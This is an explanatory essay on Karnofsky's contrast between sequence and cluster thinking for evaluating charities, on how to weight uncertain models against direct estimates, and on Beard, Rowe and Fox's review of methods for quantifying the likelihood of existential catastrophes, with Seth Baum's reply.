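Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people colonise space. A sequence thinker might cut the estimated value of the space charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn for various doubts. Together these cuts divide the estimate by 8,000, but the space charity can still rank higher if the initial estimate is large enough. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one point in the space charity's favour, and might still prefer the vaccines because of expert opinion and the better record of similar charities.

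Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking is that one bad component can ruin a long chain. He cites Robin Hanson's ten conditions for signing up for cryonics, each given a probability of 50% to 80%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the product would be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands. Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems combine several models, and that their operators would suspect a coding error if one component differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion. Expert opinion and past records may also reflect considerations that the modeller has not thought of.

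One advantage of sequence thinking is that other people can check the reasoning. An experienced guard may sense, without being able to say why, that a museum is easy to rob. That knowledge is valuable, but nobody can check it, and the guard's estimate may shift after a colleague mentions a number. With a model, a critic can dispute the 10% chance of disabling the alarm, replace it and see what changes. Karnofsky thinks this makes sequence thinking better for discussion, for understanding a subject deeply and for reaching unconventional conclusions. But explicit numbers can also mislead, because a result such as 0.6% can look like a measurement when it is a product of guesses.

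Robert Wiblin objects in the comments that cluster thinking can be insensitive to scale. If astronomers found that the universe was 10²² times larger than they had thought, the case for colonising space might already have the maximum score, so nothing would change. He suspects that cluster thinking fails less often, but that it fails when the stakes are highest. Nick Beckstead worries about rationalisation, because someone with ten arguments can lose one and point to the other nine. Karnofsky accepts that danger. On scale, he replies that the limit he puts on an argument's weight rises with certainty, so a well-supported argument about something enormous can still determine the conclusion.

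Much of this dispute depends on how analysts treat an uncertain model. Suppose a model is typically off by a factor of 1,000, its errors are independent of the direct estimate's, and d is still 1.6. The weighting formula then gives the model a weight of 5%. Even if the model's answer is a billion times the direct estimate, the combined estimate is less than three times the direct one. But if the analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is exactly right, the expected value is ten million times the direct estimate. Cotton-Barratt points out that neither assumption can be quite true, since no model is exactly right and separate models are rarely independent.

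In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky tries to formalize the argument. Beckstead tested its formula on two models, one giving 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10 and the other 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. The result is 1,089, although the second model makes any value near 1,000 almost impossible. Karnofsky defended the answer, but the gap between the two estimates is about 90 times what their uncertainties would lead anyone to expect. At least one of the uncertainties must be badly wrong, and an average is of little use until someone finds out which. Karnofsky also conceded that the formula treats models as independent and so exaggerates what each extra model adds.

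He uses sequence thinking to explore a question and cluster thinking to make the final choice. This is reasonable for choosing between charities, where the calculation is often speculative. He agrees that in some engineering problems the explicit model is so much more robust than any other perspective that the decision should rest on it alone.

### Risks with no track record

Nobody can measure m, d or ρ for a catastrophe that has never happened. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews how researchers estimate the risk of such catastrophes. It rates ten methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, usefulness and accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply them). Every method scored low on at least one criterion. Fault trees, for instance, did better than individual opinion on rigour but were harder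 to use.

An explicit model did not guarantee agreement either. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Beard and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that researchers should choose according to their resources and purpose. They want wider use of structured methods such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of each other's reasons and revise their answers. But they reject a proposal by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel to show a panel the results of every method before asking it for an overall judgement, because this could make diverse perspectives too similar. Recording each expert's direct estimate beforehand would preserve much of that diversity.

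Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), observes in his reply that the methods with better results were generally harder to use, and he sees no shortcuts. GCRI summarises the reply in *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and colleagues accept the trade-off but argue that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original review gives some examples that take little effort, such as explaining an estimate's reasoning and stating its uncertainty.

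Baum also warns that the probability of an existential catastrophe depends on severity. A model may estimate the chance of a nuclear war, while a person directly estimates the chance of one that destroys civilisation. If the first chance is 1% and one nuclear war in ten would destroy civilisation, the second is 0.1%. The two estimates differ tenfold but are consistent, so an analyst should check that both concern the same outcome before averaging them or looking for an error.

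Sometimes the two estimates don't need to be combined. Baum argues that quantifying a risk matters only when it affects a decision. If a safeguard is worth buying whenever the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 1,000, and the estimates are 1 in 50 and 1 in 200, any weighted average of them supports buying it.
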